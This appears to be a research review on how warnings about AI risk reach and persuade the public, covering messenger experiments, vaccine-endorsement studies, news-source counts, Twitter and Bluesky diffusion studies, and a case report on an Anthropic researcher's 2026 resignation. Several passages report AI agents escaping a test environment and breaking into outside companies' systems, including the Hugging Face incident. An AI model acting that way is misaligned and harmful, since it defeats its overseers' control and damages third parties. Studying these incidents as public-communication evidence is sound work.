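Most of these researchers measured people's views within minutes of their reading the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later. By then, whether respondents wanted politicians to intervene and which policies they preferred no longer differed between those who had read the optimistic, balanced or pessimistic statement and those who had read none, or among the three groups of readers.

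The follow-up survey was large enough that it would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's original effect of almost 7 points if it had fully persisted, but it could easily have missed an effect of 3 points. Trump's election and the collapse of the German government came between the two surveys and may have made people forget a short text about robots.

Battiston and colleagues suggest another reason: messages that only remind people of a subject wear off faster than those that teach them something new. This fits Hovland and Weiss's experiment, in which informative articles from trusted sources still had about half their effect after four weeks. A warning that describes a specific incident might therefore have a longer-lasting effect than a politician's general statement about the future of work.

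Repetition may matter more than any single text. Hou and colleagues note that an effect too small to detect in one session could build up over months of exposure. People who follow the news have seen many warnings about AI since 2023, and an experiment in which they read one text can't measure the effect of those earlier warnings.

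## Experiments on who delivers the message

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of fictional politician made every statement, so the results can't show whether a scientist or a priest would have persuaded more people. Testing that requires keeping the words the same and changing the name attached to them, as Hovland and Weiss did with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Few researchers have done this for AI, and the best evidence on how much the name matters comes from other subjects, especially vaccines.

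Some studies that seem to compare messengers also vary the message. Field randomly assigned AI experts to read something by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. An earlier study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, used a video of Elon Musk, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning and several articles. If the Musk video worked better than the Hawking clip, the reason could be Musk himself or what he said.

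### The same text from different sources

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the source of a message while keeping its wording almost identical. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none. Two texts said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050. The other two said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Within each pair, one text credited the figures to scientists and the other to a news article. Participants then rated AI's impact on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table gives the differences from the average rating among people who read no text, which was 8.5.

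| | Credited to scientists | Credited to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content made a difference of about 50 points and the source at most 2. The source clearly affected only one of the many other outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues cite a similar 2019 study by Hafner and others, which tested four kinds of messenger on households' heating choices and found that only the content mattered.

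But the scientist and the reporter relaying scientists' findings were nearly the same source. Neither had a name, a party or anything obvious to gain. The experiment is good evidence that scientists don't need to deliver their figures in person, but weak evidence about whether people would react differently to the pope than to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Chinese researchers have tested sources that differ more. For *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 university students 24 negative mock posts about AI from Weibo, a Chinese social network, in May 2024. Half appeared under the profiles of people with expert credentials, such as scientists and AI executives, and half under those of popular users without such credentials. After each post, the students rated AI on seven-point scales.

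Students rated AI as slightly more useful after criticism from experts (4.77) than after criticism from non-experts (4.58). Emotional posts also led to higher ratings of usefulness than calmer ones (4.83 compared with 4.52). Liu and colleagues suggest that students distrust experts and so resist what they say. A simpler explanation is that an expert's worry makes AI seem powerful, and therefore useful. The emotional posts also made students more anxious about AI, by about 1 point when they were attributed to an expert and 0.7 points when they were attributed to a non-expert.

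Either explanation may be unnecessary, because the experts and non-experts seem to have posted different texts. Each of the 12 profiles had its own emotional post and its own calmer one. With only six expert and six non-expert profiles, a few unusual posts could produce a gap of 0.19 points. Liu and colleagues advise science communicators to use an "expert credibility paradox effect," but this result is too weak to support that advice.

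In an experiment in April 2026, Zhang (2026) showed each of 635 Chinese adults a mock Weibo post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The post was attributed to an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators, and the risk was either visible or invisible. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also reported their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post. Zhang posted the data that June under the title *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, but the description published with the data gives no results.

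The experiment had only about 106 readers per source, so it could reliably detect a difference between two sources only if that difference was at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a large effect from changing only the named source. Differences between sources may also be smaller in China than elsewhere, since large majorities of Edelman's Chinese respondents trusted every kind of messenger.

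### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face incident

American evidence on company heads comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each line.

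The first-round script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering.

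Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then describing the incident, and finally discussing future catastrophes and the rules that could prevent them. Discussing catastrophes may not be necessary to win support for the rules, because participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included federal testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" and stronger controls on exports of AI chips.

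Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation." Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives were more concerned than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Engagious also tested an optimistic script against regulation, but participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy.

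The incident may well have been more persuasive than the executives, but these groups can't establish that. Engagious changed other lines at the same time. It replaced "AI is making people dumber" with "AI is dehumanizing," which scored much better. It also added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made skeptics more receptive. The news had also changed, because Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins on July 30, the day after the first round ended.

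Small groups are another problem. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, but if each round had 20 conservatives, and the script convinced 8 of them in July and 13 in August, the difference could easily be due to chance. People in a focus group also hear one another, so one forceful skeptic can sway the others.

The main problem is that the speaker and the content changed together, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. A conservative who dismissed the first script may distrust Altman, or may dismiss predictions of catastrophe from anyone. OpenAI itself had disclosed that its models broke into outside systems, so people who believed the account were partly relying on Altman's company. Conservatives may therefore have doubted the executives' predictions more than their honesty about facts, though participants may not have known that the account came from OpenAI.

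### Quotations without names

Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. Voters read quotations from five prominent people in random order and said whether they agreed, so the survey seems at first to rank messengers.

| Speaker | What the quotation said | Agreed |
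|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must develop systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and in favor of a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The US must cut red tape and have the most AI infrastructure | 35% |
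| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Voters didn't see who made each statement, so the pope's words would have received the same 60 percent if Andreessen had said them. The figures measure how appealing each statement is, and a statement in favor of justice and reverence for life has an obvious advantage over one in favor of cutting red tape. The figures don't show that Americans would listen to Pope Leo about AI, or that they would ignore Altman if he said something similar.

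Hiding the names was a sensible way to keep voters' feelings about the speakers out of the answers. A good experiment on messengers would also show the names to a randomly chosen group. If, for example, 66 percent of that group agreed with the pope's statement, compared with 60 percent of those who didn't see his name, then showing his name would have raised agreement by 6 points.

Toscano and Stone did vary the speaker's party in a separate experiment. They randomly assigned a candidate's party and position, then asked voters whether the position would make them more or less likely to support the candidate. In the states where Trump did best in 2024, even Republican-aligned voters said they would be less likely to support a Republican who wanted to block state AI laws. People often misjudge how they will vote, but the result suggests that a party label isn't enough to win support for an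 unpopular position.

### Party and expert cues on vaccines

The largest experiments on named messengers date from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 responses. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, the researchers described a safe and effective one to about 15,000 Americans and asked how likely they were to get it. Some participants also read that a particular person had endorsed it. In spring 2021, the researchers repeated this with about 7,200 people who were still unvaccinated. The table shows the change in the share who said they were likely to get the vaccine, compared with people who read no endorsement.

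| Endorser | Date | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | October 2020 | −9.2 |
| Anthony Fauci, government infectious disease expert | October 2020 | +5.5 |
| Joe Biden | Spring 2021 | −9.7 |
| Barack Obama | Spring 2021 | −10.9 |

Trump's endorsement put Democrats off the vaccine but encouraged strong Republicans. Fauci's endorsement affected both parties similarly, and when the two men endorsed the vaccine together, the negative effect of Trump's name disappeared. The question said that the vaccine had gone through fast-track approval, and the election was weeks away, so some Democrats may have reacted not out of spite but because they took Trump's support as a sign that he had rushed it.

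By spring 2021, Fauci's name no longer helped. Trump had begun to attack him after losing the election, but the sample had also changed, because it no longer included most of the people eager for a vaccine. For the same reason, the results for Biden and Obama don't show how the whole public would have reacted to them.

Endorsements by institutions were less risky. In June 2021, adding the words "Following CDC recommendations" to one of three possible rules on masks raised support for that rule by 6 points, about equally among Republicans and Democrats. (The CDC is the federal public health agency.) In September, when the recommendation was different and already popular, the same words added 1.5 points.

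Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that information is safer than endorsements, since a longer text about a coming winter surge raised people's intention to get a booster by 8 points in both parties. But that text also said that "doctors and researchers" were warning of the surge and that the CDC recommended boosters. Part of the effect may have come from mentioning these experts, so the contrast between information and endorsements is less clear.

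They also tested friends, whom Americans say they trust most on AI. Unvaccinated people imagined hearing about a more contagious variant from a friend, their doctor or the CDC, and the source made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against friends' influence, because an imagined conversation lacks whatever makes a real friend persuasive, and these people were so hard to persuade that adding more alarming facts had no clear effect either.

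Party leaders can persuade their own supporters. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) found that seeing endorsements from Republican leaders raised unvaccinated Republicans' intentions to get vaccinated by 5.7 percent compared with a neutral message, and by 7 percent compared with endorsements from Democratic leaders. In *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), correcting misinformation about a new vaccine reduced fear of it among both Democrats and Republicans, but only when the correction came from leaders of their own party.

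These results suggest that a well-known name could raise or lower agreement with a warning about AI by up to about 10 points, and often by much less. ScienceBlog reported that Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists, so the effects of scientists' names may be at the lower end of this range. The effect of a politician's name will depend on how clearly people connect AI with one party.

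### Evidence from the other side

A person's name can also change how people receive scientific evidence that someone else produced. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, found an unusual case in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used the same evidence under both Trump and Biden to defend letting farmers spray citrus trees with antibiotics. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some of their 5,566 Democratic participants that the evidence came from Trump's EPA and others that it came from Biden's.

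Support for keeping the spraying legal was 28.6 percent among participants who read about Biden's EPA and 21.1 percent among those who read about Trump's. Those who read about Trump's EPA also gave more of a one-dollar bonus to an organization that opposed the spraying (39 cents compared with 34). Three days later, in a survey that appeared unrelated, the two groups were willing to pay about the same for orange juice.

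Both groups had also read about possible risks of the spraying. Support was 46.9 percent among people who had read about neither the risks nor the EPA's defense, so even a president readers liked didn't make up for the worry the subject had raised.

People don't seem to discount a message because AI wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying student athletes. The messages were no less persuasive when people were told that AI had written them. In experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to arguments against their own views when they thought the arguments came from AI, perhaps because they expected a machine to be impartial.

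That advantage shrinks if people think the AI is politically biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). In December 2025 and January 2026, they had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photo of Altman with a politician from that party and facts about his donations or statements. Altman has given money to Democrats and to Trump's inaugural fund, so the researchers could use true facts to make him look like an opponent to either side.

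Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less (margin of error 16 to 40 percent). The share who completely changed their minds was 34 percent without a warning and 22 percent with the stronger one. The warning worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats. A general statement that AI systems can be biased had almost no effect. People who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, so they weren't simply ignoring ChatGPT.

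The topics were economic, and a single short conversation isn't much like months of using a chatbot. Still, the result suggests how attacks on a messenger might affect warnings about AI risk. A politician who calls a worried scientist a partisan could weaken the scientist's warning without answering it, though the warning might keep most of its effect. Attacks on a speaker's motives may work too. In one part of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers told some participants about a chatbot's specific motives before it tried to persuade them. Researchers could run a similar test by telling people what a company head stands to gain from a warning.

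### The missing experiment

None of these researchers attributed the same warning about frontier AI to different real people. One obstacle is that they can't honestly tell participants that Pope Leo said something he didn't. Burnitt and colleagues relied on a coincidence to get around this, but open letters offer an easier way, since everyone who signs one endorses the same words.

Altman, Amodei and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. An October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its signers include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, Susan Rice, who worked for Obama and Biden, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Researchers could show people each statement with the name of one of these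 signers or with no name, and show another group nothing. Comparing the named and unnamed versions would show whether Hinton's name helps or Altman's hurts.

Three more groups could read an account of the Hugging Face incident. One version would credit the facts to OpenAI, another to a newspaper that reported them, and the third to nobody.

Everyone would then say how likely they think extinction is, whether they want AI development to slow down and which issues matter most to their vote. At the end they would get a link for contacting their representative, and the researchers would record who used it. A month later, the researchers would repeat the questions and also ask whose warning each person remembered reading. If Hovland and Weiss's sleeper effect applies to AI, people who had doubted the speaker should agree with the warning more than they did at first.

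This makes 12 groups. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two names takes about 1,600 people per group, or roughly 19,000 in all, fewer than in either of Baxter-King and colleagues' experiments on masks. With groups of that size, the researchers could detect a name that worked 10 points better among Republicans than among Democrats, but they would often miss a smaller gap. They could also check the hint from Engagious' focus groups. If conservatives believed the account of the break-in just as readily when it came from OpenAI, but were less likely to accept the warning about extinction when it carried Altman's name, they would be rejecting his forecast but not his company's account of a past event.

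## Studies of news and social media: who is heard

Outside an experiment, people hear a warning only if a reporter quotes it, a podcaster invites the person who gave it, or other users repost it. Researchers study this by counting who is quoted in news articles and tracing who reposts whom on social media.

### Whom reporters quote

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) found 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. That is too many to read, so researchers pick some outlets and dates, have people or software label the articles, and count the speakers.

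The best-known early count is Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), which analyzed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, and 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The release also reports that a third of the articles were based on industry sources, whereas the Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that industry made up 33 percent of all the separate sources. The second version fits better with the Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, which puts academics at around 17 percent of sources, because both accounts report almost twice as many industry sources as academic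 ones.

Later researchers also found that industry was heard more than other groups, though they counted different things. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker used trained coders to record who interpreted AI in eight newspapers, in coverage ending two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted the people whom the *New York Times* quoted. The newest count, in Sanchis's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) for the media-monitoring firm CARMA, covers 6,006 articles.

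| | Outlets and period | Industry | Academics | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, 2018 | 33% | 17% | about 6% |
| Zai and colleagues, leaving out journalists | Eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, 2020–22 | 36% | 31% | 9% |
| Barakat | *New York Times*, January–March 2024 | 67% | part of the other 33% | part of the other 33% |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets in 45 markets, January–June 2026 | 55% | 14% | 22% |

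These figures don't show that industry's share doubled and then fell. Barakat's sample seems to include general technology news, in which reporters naturally quote technology companies. One of its articles was about a lawsuit between Musk's company X and a group that studies hate speech. Sanchis counted executives in any business, including those who announced that AI would replace some of their staff.

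Even two counts by the same firm are hard to compare. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* attributes 43 percent of the commentary in 2025 to chief executives. Sanchis' chart for 2026 attributes 30 percent to them and 25 percent to other senior executives, though she writes in her summary that chief executives made up almost half. The apparent fall could come from sorting executives differently.

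A group can also supply a large share of the commentary while appearing in a small share of the articles. In CARMA's 2025 data, chief executives featured in just over one article in ten, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

Journalists supplied 63 percent of the interpretations of AI in their own newspaper articles, according to Zai and colleagues' human coders. When the researchers ran software on the same newspapers, politicians made up 33 percent of the actors, compared with 3 percent in the human count. The software counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence, so it would count the president as a political voice on AI in "The president visited a chip factory," although the president said nothing about AI.

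Executives appear so often because they have news to announce and only they can describe an unreleased product. Another reason is that business publications produce a lot of the coverage. In the sample for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* supplied about a quarter of the 7,983 American articles.

Executives who are quoted often can still get unfavorable coverage. Sanchis found that 11 percent of the coverage of chief executives and AI was about layoffs, and just over half of those articles were negative. But companies do seem to benefit when nobody else is quoted. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that coverage in three leading American newspapers was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. Barakat noticed that the industry also had a subtler advantage in the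 *New York Times*, which called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert."

CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries, and they trusted academics on AI more than any of the other six groups it asked about, including chief executives and journalists. Yet academics supply about a seventh of the commentary. In its 2019 study of British and American news, the Reuters Institute found that only 6 percent of the academics quoted were women. It also noted that more and more academic AI researchers have ties to companies, which makes it harder to separate academics from industry, the two largest groups in most of these counts.

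### Coverage of extinction risk

The two open letters of 2023 brought extinction risk into the news, but no count in the table above measures how much coverage it has had since. The nearest evidence is about AI risks in general. Sanchis found that loss of human oversight was the most prominent AI risk in the news in 2025, but that cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. Loss of oversight is a much broader worry than extinction, since it includes a bank that can't explain why its software refused a loan.

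Coverage of AI as a whole became more negative. CARMA rated 13 percent of it negative in 2025 and 28 percent in early 2026, while the positive share fell from 57 to 47 percent. Sanchis attributes the change to stories about lawsuits, fake images, war and job losses. Vicsek and colleagues likewise found that the three American newspapers were cautious about AI but wrote more about its present effects than about speculative futures. Coverage can therefore become more negative without mentioning extinction much more often. All of these counts end before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July 2026 and before Coxon resigned, so they don't measure how those events affected coverage.

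Who speaks about AI in the news may have changed more than the amount of coverage. Zai and colleagues found that in the years before ChatGPT, scientists tended to appear in articles that presented AI as humanity's salvation or its downfall. The researchers put both in one category, so the scientists could have been predicting either. By 2026, one of the most prominent people warning of catastrophe was Dario Amodei, the head of an AI company. His share of coverage among the AI industry's ten most visible leaders rose from 4 percent in 2025 to 17 percent in early 2026, behind only Musk (30 percent) and Altman (28 percent).

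Amodei had been warning about AI for years, but Sanchis thinks the rise came from Anthropic's disputes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. Many of the new articles were probably about those disputes, though their readers may also have read his warnings.

### Podcasts and video channels

The most popular podcasts have larger audiences than most newspapers, and their guests can talk for hours. A count of quotations doesn't measure audience size or speaking time. Suppose ten newspapers each quote a chief executive in an article that 50,000 people read, and one podcaster interviews a worried scientist for an audience of 5 million. The count would put the executive ahead by ten to one, even though the scientist had ten times the audience.

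AI is a growing topic on the world's 100 most popular podcasts, according to Sanchis, who describes them as a place where chief executives go to express positive views. Sundar Pichai of Google called AI the most profound technology his company has worked on, and Denis Machuel, who runs the staffing company Adecco, said talk of a "jobpocalypse" is overblown. But Sanchis' list contains only podcasts that featured chief executives, so it doesn't indicate how often hosts invite critics. Joe Rogan, for example, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety advocate.

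Audience figures for podcasts and videos can overstate how many voters a show reaches. A person can download an episode and never play it, or click on a video and leave after a minute. Subscribers skip episodes, and an American show has listeners abroad who can't vote in the United States. Newspaper subscriber counts have a similar problem, because many subscribers don't read a given article on AI.

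Even listening to a whole episode isn't evidence that someone was persuaded, because people who already worry about AI may seek out a host who shares their worries. A large audience shows only that a speaker had the chance to persuade many people.

### How researchers trace a message

On social media, researchers can see more of what happens after someone hears a message, because reposting leaves a record. Serafino and colleagues studied Twitter in the five months before the 2020 US election. They took 72.7 million tweets that named a presidential candidate and linked to one of 69 news outlets, and sorted the accounts into five types.

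| Type | Who belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A news outlet's own accounts | CNN |
| Opinion leader | Politicians, and journalists whose profile links to a news outlet | Jonathan Landay, a Reuters reporter |
| Opinion-leading influencer | Politicians and journalists who are also among the 1,000 most influential accounts | Donald Trump, Joe Biden |
| Influencer | Everyone else among those 1,000 | Donald Trump Jr. |
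| Adopter | All remaining accounts | An ordinary user |

They chose the 1,000 with a formula that gives higher scores to accounts whose contacts are themselves well connected. An account's score is its number of contacts minus one, multiplied by the sum of the same figure for each of its contacts. An account with 11 contacts who have 101 contacts each scores 10 × 1,100 = 11,000. An account with 101 contacts who have only two each scores 100 × 101 = 10,100, so it ranks lower even though it has about nine times as many contacts.

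Next, Serafino and colleagues drew a link from one account to another whenever the second had retweeted the first, and recorded how often it had done so. They removed links that were weaker than they would expect given how active and popular the two accounts were, which left about half. Then they grouped accounts by their distance from the news outlets. Accounts that had retweeted an outlet more than once formed the first step, accounts that had retweeted someone in the first step formed the second, and so on. Each account appeared only once, at the earliest possible step.

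This procedure can only estimate the routes, because Twitter's data don't record them. If Ana posts an article, Ben retweets it, and Carla retweets it after seeing it on Ben's page, the data show Carla retweeting Ana, with no sign that she found it through Ben. The researchers inferred likely routes from months of users' habits, and the results probably understate how often ordinary users pass things on.

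On this map, 5 percent of accounts were one step from a news outlet, 55 percent were two steps away and 39 percent three. Most people who shared the news had apparently received it through someone else. In the second step, opinion leaders outside the top 1,000 accounted for 10 percent of the links. Influencers who were also opinion leaders accounted for 31 percent, other influencers for 27.5 percent and adopters for 31.2 percent. Serafino and colleagues conclude that traditional opinion leaders matter much less than they used to, unless they also become influencers.

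That conclusion depends on how "opinion leader" is defined. In the original two-step theory, an opinion leader was often a neighbor or cousin who followed the news, whom Serafino and colleagues would class as an adopter. By that definition, the 31 percent for adopters is evidence that personal influence persists online. The influencers' large share is also less surprising because the researchers chose them for being central to the retweeting.

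The routes differed by the outlet's politics. Influencers accounted for 35 percent of second-step links for news from right-leaning outlets, compared with 24 percent for left-leaning outlets, and news from right-leaning outlets more often took three steps or more. Nobody has yet shown that AI news travels in the same way, but if it does, a warning in a newspaper would depend more on influencers to reach conservatives than to reach liberals.

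In *Beyond Direct Retweets*, Maggioni, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) studied whether messages cross from one camp to another. They took Italian Twitter accounts that discussed COVID-19 in early 2020 and grouped them into communities by whose posts they shared. They then simulated random walks from account to account along the retweet links. Short walks mostly stayed in the community where they began, and longer ones more often ended in another. This is partly a result of the method, since a long enough random walk will usually leave any group that has links to others. Some communities also became endpoints more often than their size or direct links would suggest, which is a more informative result. Maggioni and colleagues stress that these walks aren't the paths of real tweets.

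### Posts about AI

The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause let researchers study how a public warning affects online conversation. Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, collected tweets from about two weeks before and after March 28, when major media reported the letter. They searched for ChatGPT or OpenAI together with technical terms such as "LLM," so the tweets came mostly from people who already knew the subject.

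The number of tweets containing "risk," "danger" or "harm" jumped on March 28 and returned to its usual level the next day. The average tone of the tweets hardly changed, but tone is hard to measure. One of the two programs that Jess and Bayhan used rated a tweet about Italy's ban on ChatGPT slightly positive, and the other rated it strongly negative. The paper is also inconsistent about who caused the jump. It attributes much of the jump to retweets of a few influential accounts in one place, and describes the words as dispersed across the network in another.

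Jess and Bayhan then compared the influence of Musk, who had signed the letter, with that of Altman. They counted everyone who interacted with each man, everyone who later interacted with those people, and so on. Musk's chain reached 799 of the 1,323 accounts and Altman's reached 708. But a person could join Musk's chain by replying to someone who had once mentioned him, even if the reply was about something else. Musk didn't tweet directly about the letter during the study, and most accounts were already in both chains by March 25. The counts show that people in a small, active network are easy to connect, but they are weak evidence of who changed anyone's mind.

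Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tried more carefully to separate people who react to the news from people who pick up a subject from each other. They followed 17 groups on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The release became big news a week later, on January 27, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value.

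The researchers looked at users who followed no one who was posting about DeepSeek at the time. If such a user began posting about it on January 27, they had presumably heard about it elsewhere, such as in a newspaper. The researchers compared how often this happened with how often it happened in a quiet period. They then used a mathematical model to estimate how strongly the subject spread through the accounts that members followed. In the last column of the table, a figure above 1 means that interest could grow within the group on its own, and a figure below 1 means that it would die out without more news from outside.

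| Group | Share who posted about DeepSeek | Direct reaction, compared with a quiet period | Peak spread within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists for AI | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
| Activists against AI | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

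The two groups of activists reacted to the news almost equally strongly, but the subject spread further among those who favor AI, and their interest peaked a day and a half later. Economists reacted far more strongly than usual, perhaps because of the stock market, but prompted little further reaction from each other. A large reaction to a news event is therefore weak evidence that people will spread it among themselves.

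The figures are less certain than the general pattern. Huynh and colleagues give no margins of error, and the activist groups had only 349 and 588 members. The model counts people who return to the subject as new participants, so it overestimated the number of participants in one group by a factor of 2.4. It also counts any delayed reaction to the news as spread within the group. For example, two economists who follow each other may both post on January 29 because they read the same newspaper that morning.

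These groups also don't resemble the public. The researchers found them through "starter packs," lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers, which favor people who are already prominent. Even among the activists for AI, four out of five never posted about DeepSeek, so the data don't show their opinions. The researchers searched only for the name, so those who did post may have been praising the model, mocking it or worrying about their Nvidia shares.

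A social media company could find out much more by hiding a warning about AI from a random half of the poster's followers, then comparing how many in each half went on to discuss the subject. To learn whether the post changed their beliefs, the company would also have to survey both halves, including the people who never post.

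## Case report: the Anthropic resignation of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, as The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) recounts. The announcement started a worldwide argument about extinction and had 170 million views about a week later. Coxon was an unlikely person to start that argument. He was 27 and had been active on X only since January. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A former OpenAI colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher," according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile reprinted by Hindustan Times.

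### The first day

Coxon posted seven messages in a row shortly after 5 p.m. California time. In the first, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." In the third, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." He also gave a reason for hope, writing that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American AI companies to agree on a slower pace. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* included this point in its Croatian translation.

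He had arranged some publicity. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before the thread, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI to forecast AI development, shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes, according to *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung.

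Evan Hubinger's reply gave reporters a second story. At Anthropic, Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

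Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the post numbers, which X assigns by time. It was still September 8 in California but already September 9 in Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) says he replied within minutes, while Stanciuc says he replied the following day.

Hubinger endorsed a somewhat weaker claim than Coxon's, because his estimate covered ten years and the end of the decade was only about four years away. Joe Benton's confirmation was less independent than it looked. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, described Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher and quoted him calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate." But Benton had left Anthropic in late August, and he and Coxon had been on the same British mathematics team at school, according to Hindustan Times. At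 OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors the company's AI agents, put the risk of extinction at 70 percent unless governments or companies act.

The table shows how the view count grew, as Kleine Zeitung, Lichtenberg, the Los Angeles Times and paddo reported it.

| When | Views of Coxon's first post |
|---|---|
| After 24 hours | More than 90 million |
| September 10 | More than 100 million |
| September 11 | More than 150 million |
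| September 13 | 169 million |
| The following week | 171 million |

More than half of the views came on the first day, and the count had almost stopped rising by the end of the week. Kleine Zeitung wrote that 171 million people had read the post, but one person can add several views, and many viewers probably scrolled past without reading it.

Fewer people saw Coxon's third post, which contained the line about everyone dying, than saw the first. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the third post on September 10 with 24.1 million views. The first had more than 100 million by then. Most people who saw Coxon's resignation on X would therefore have learned of the extinction claim, if at all, from a news report or someone else's post.

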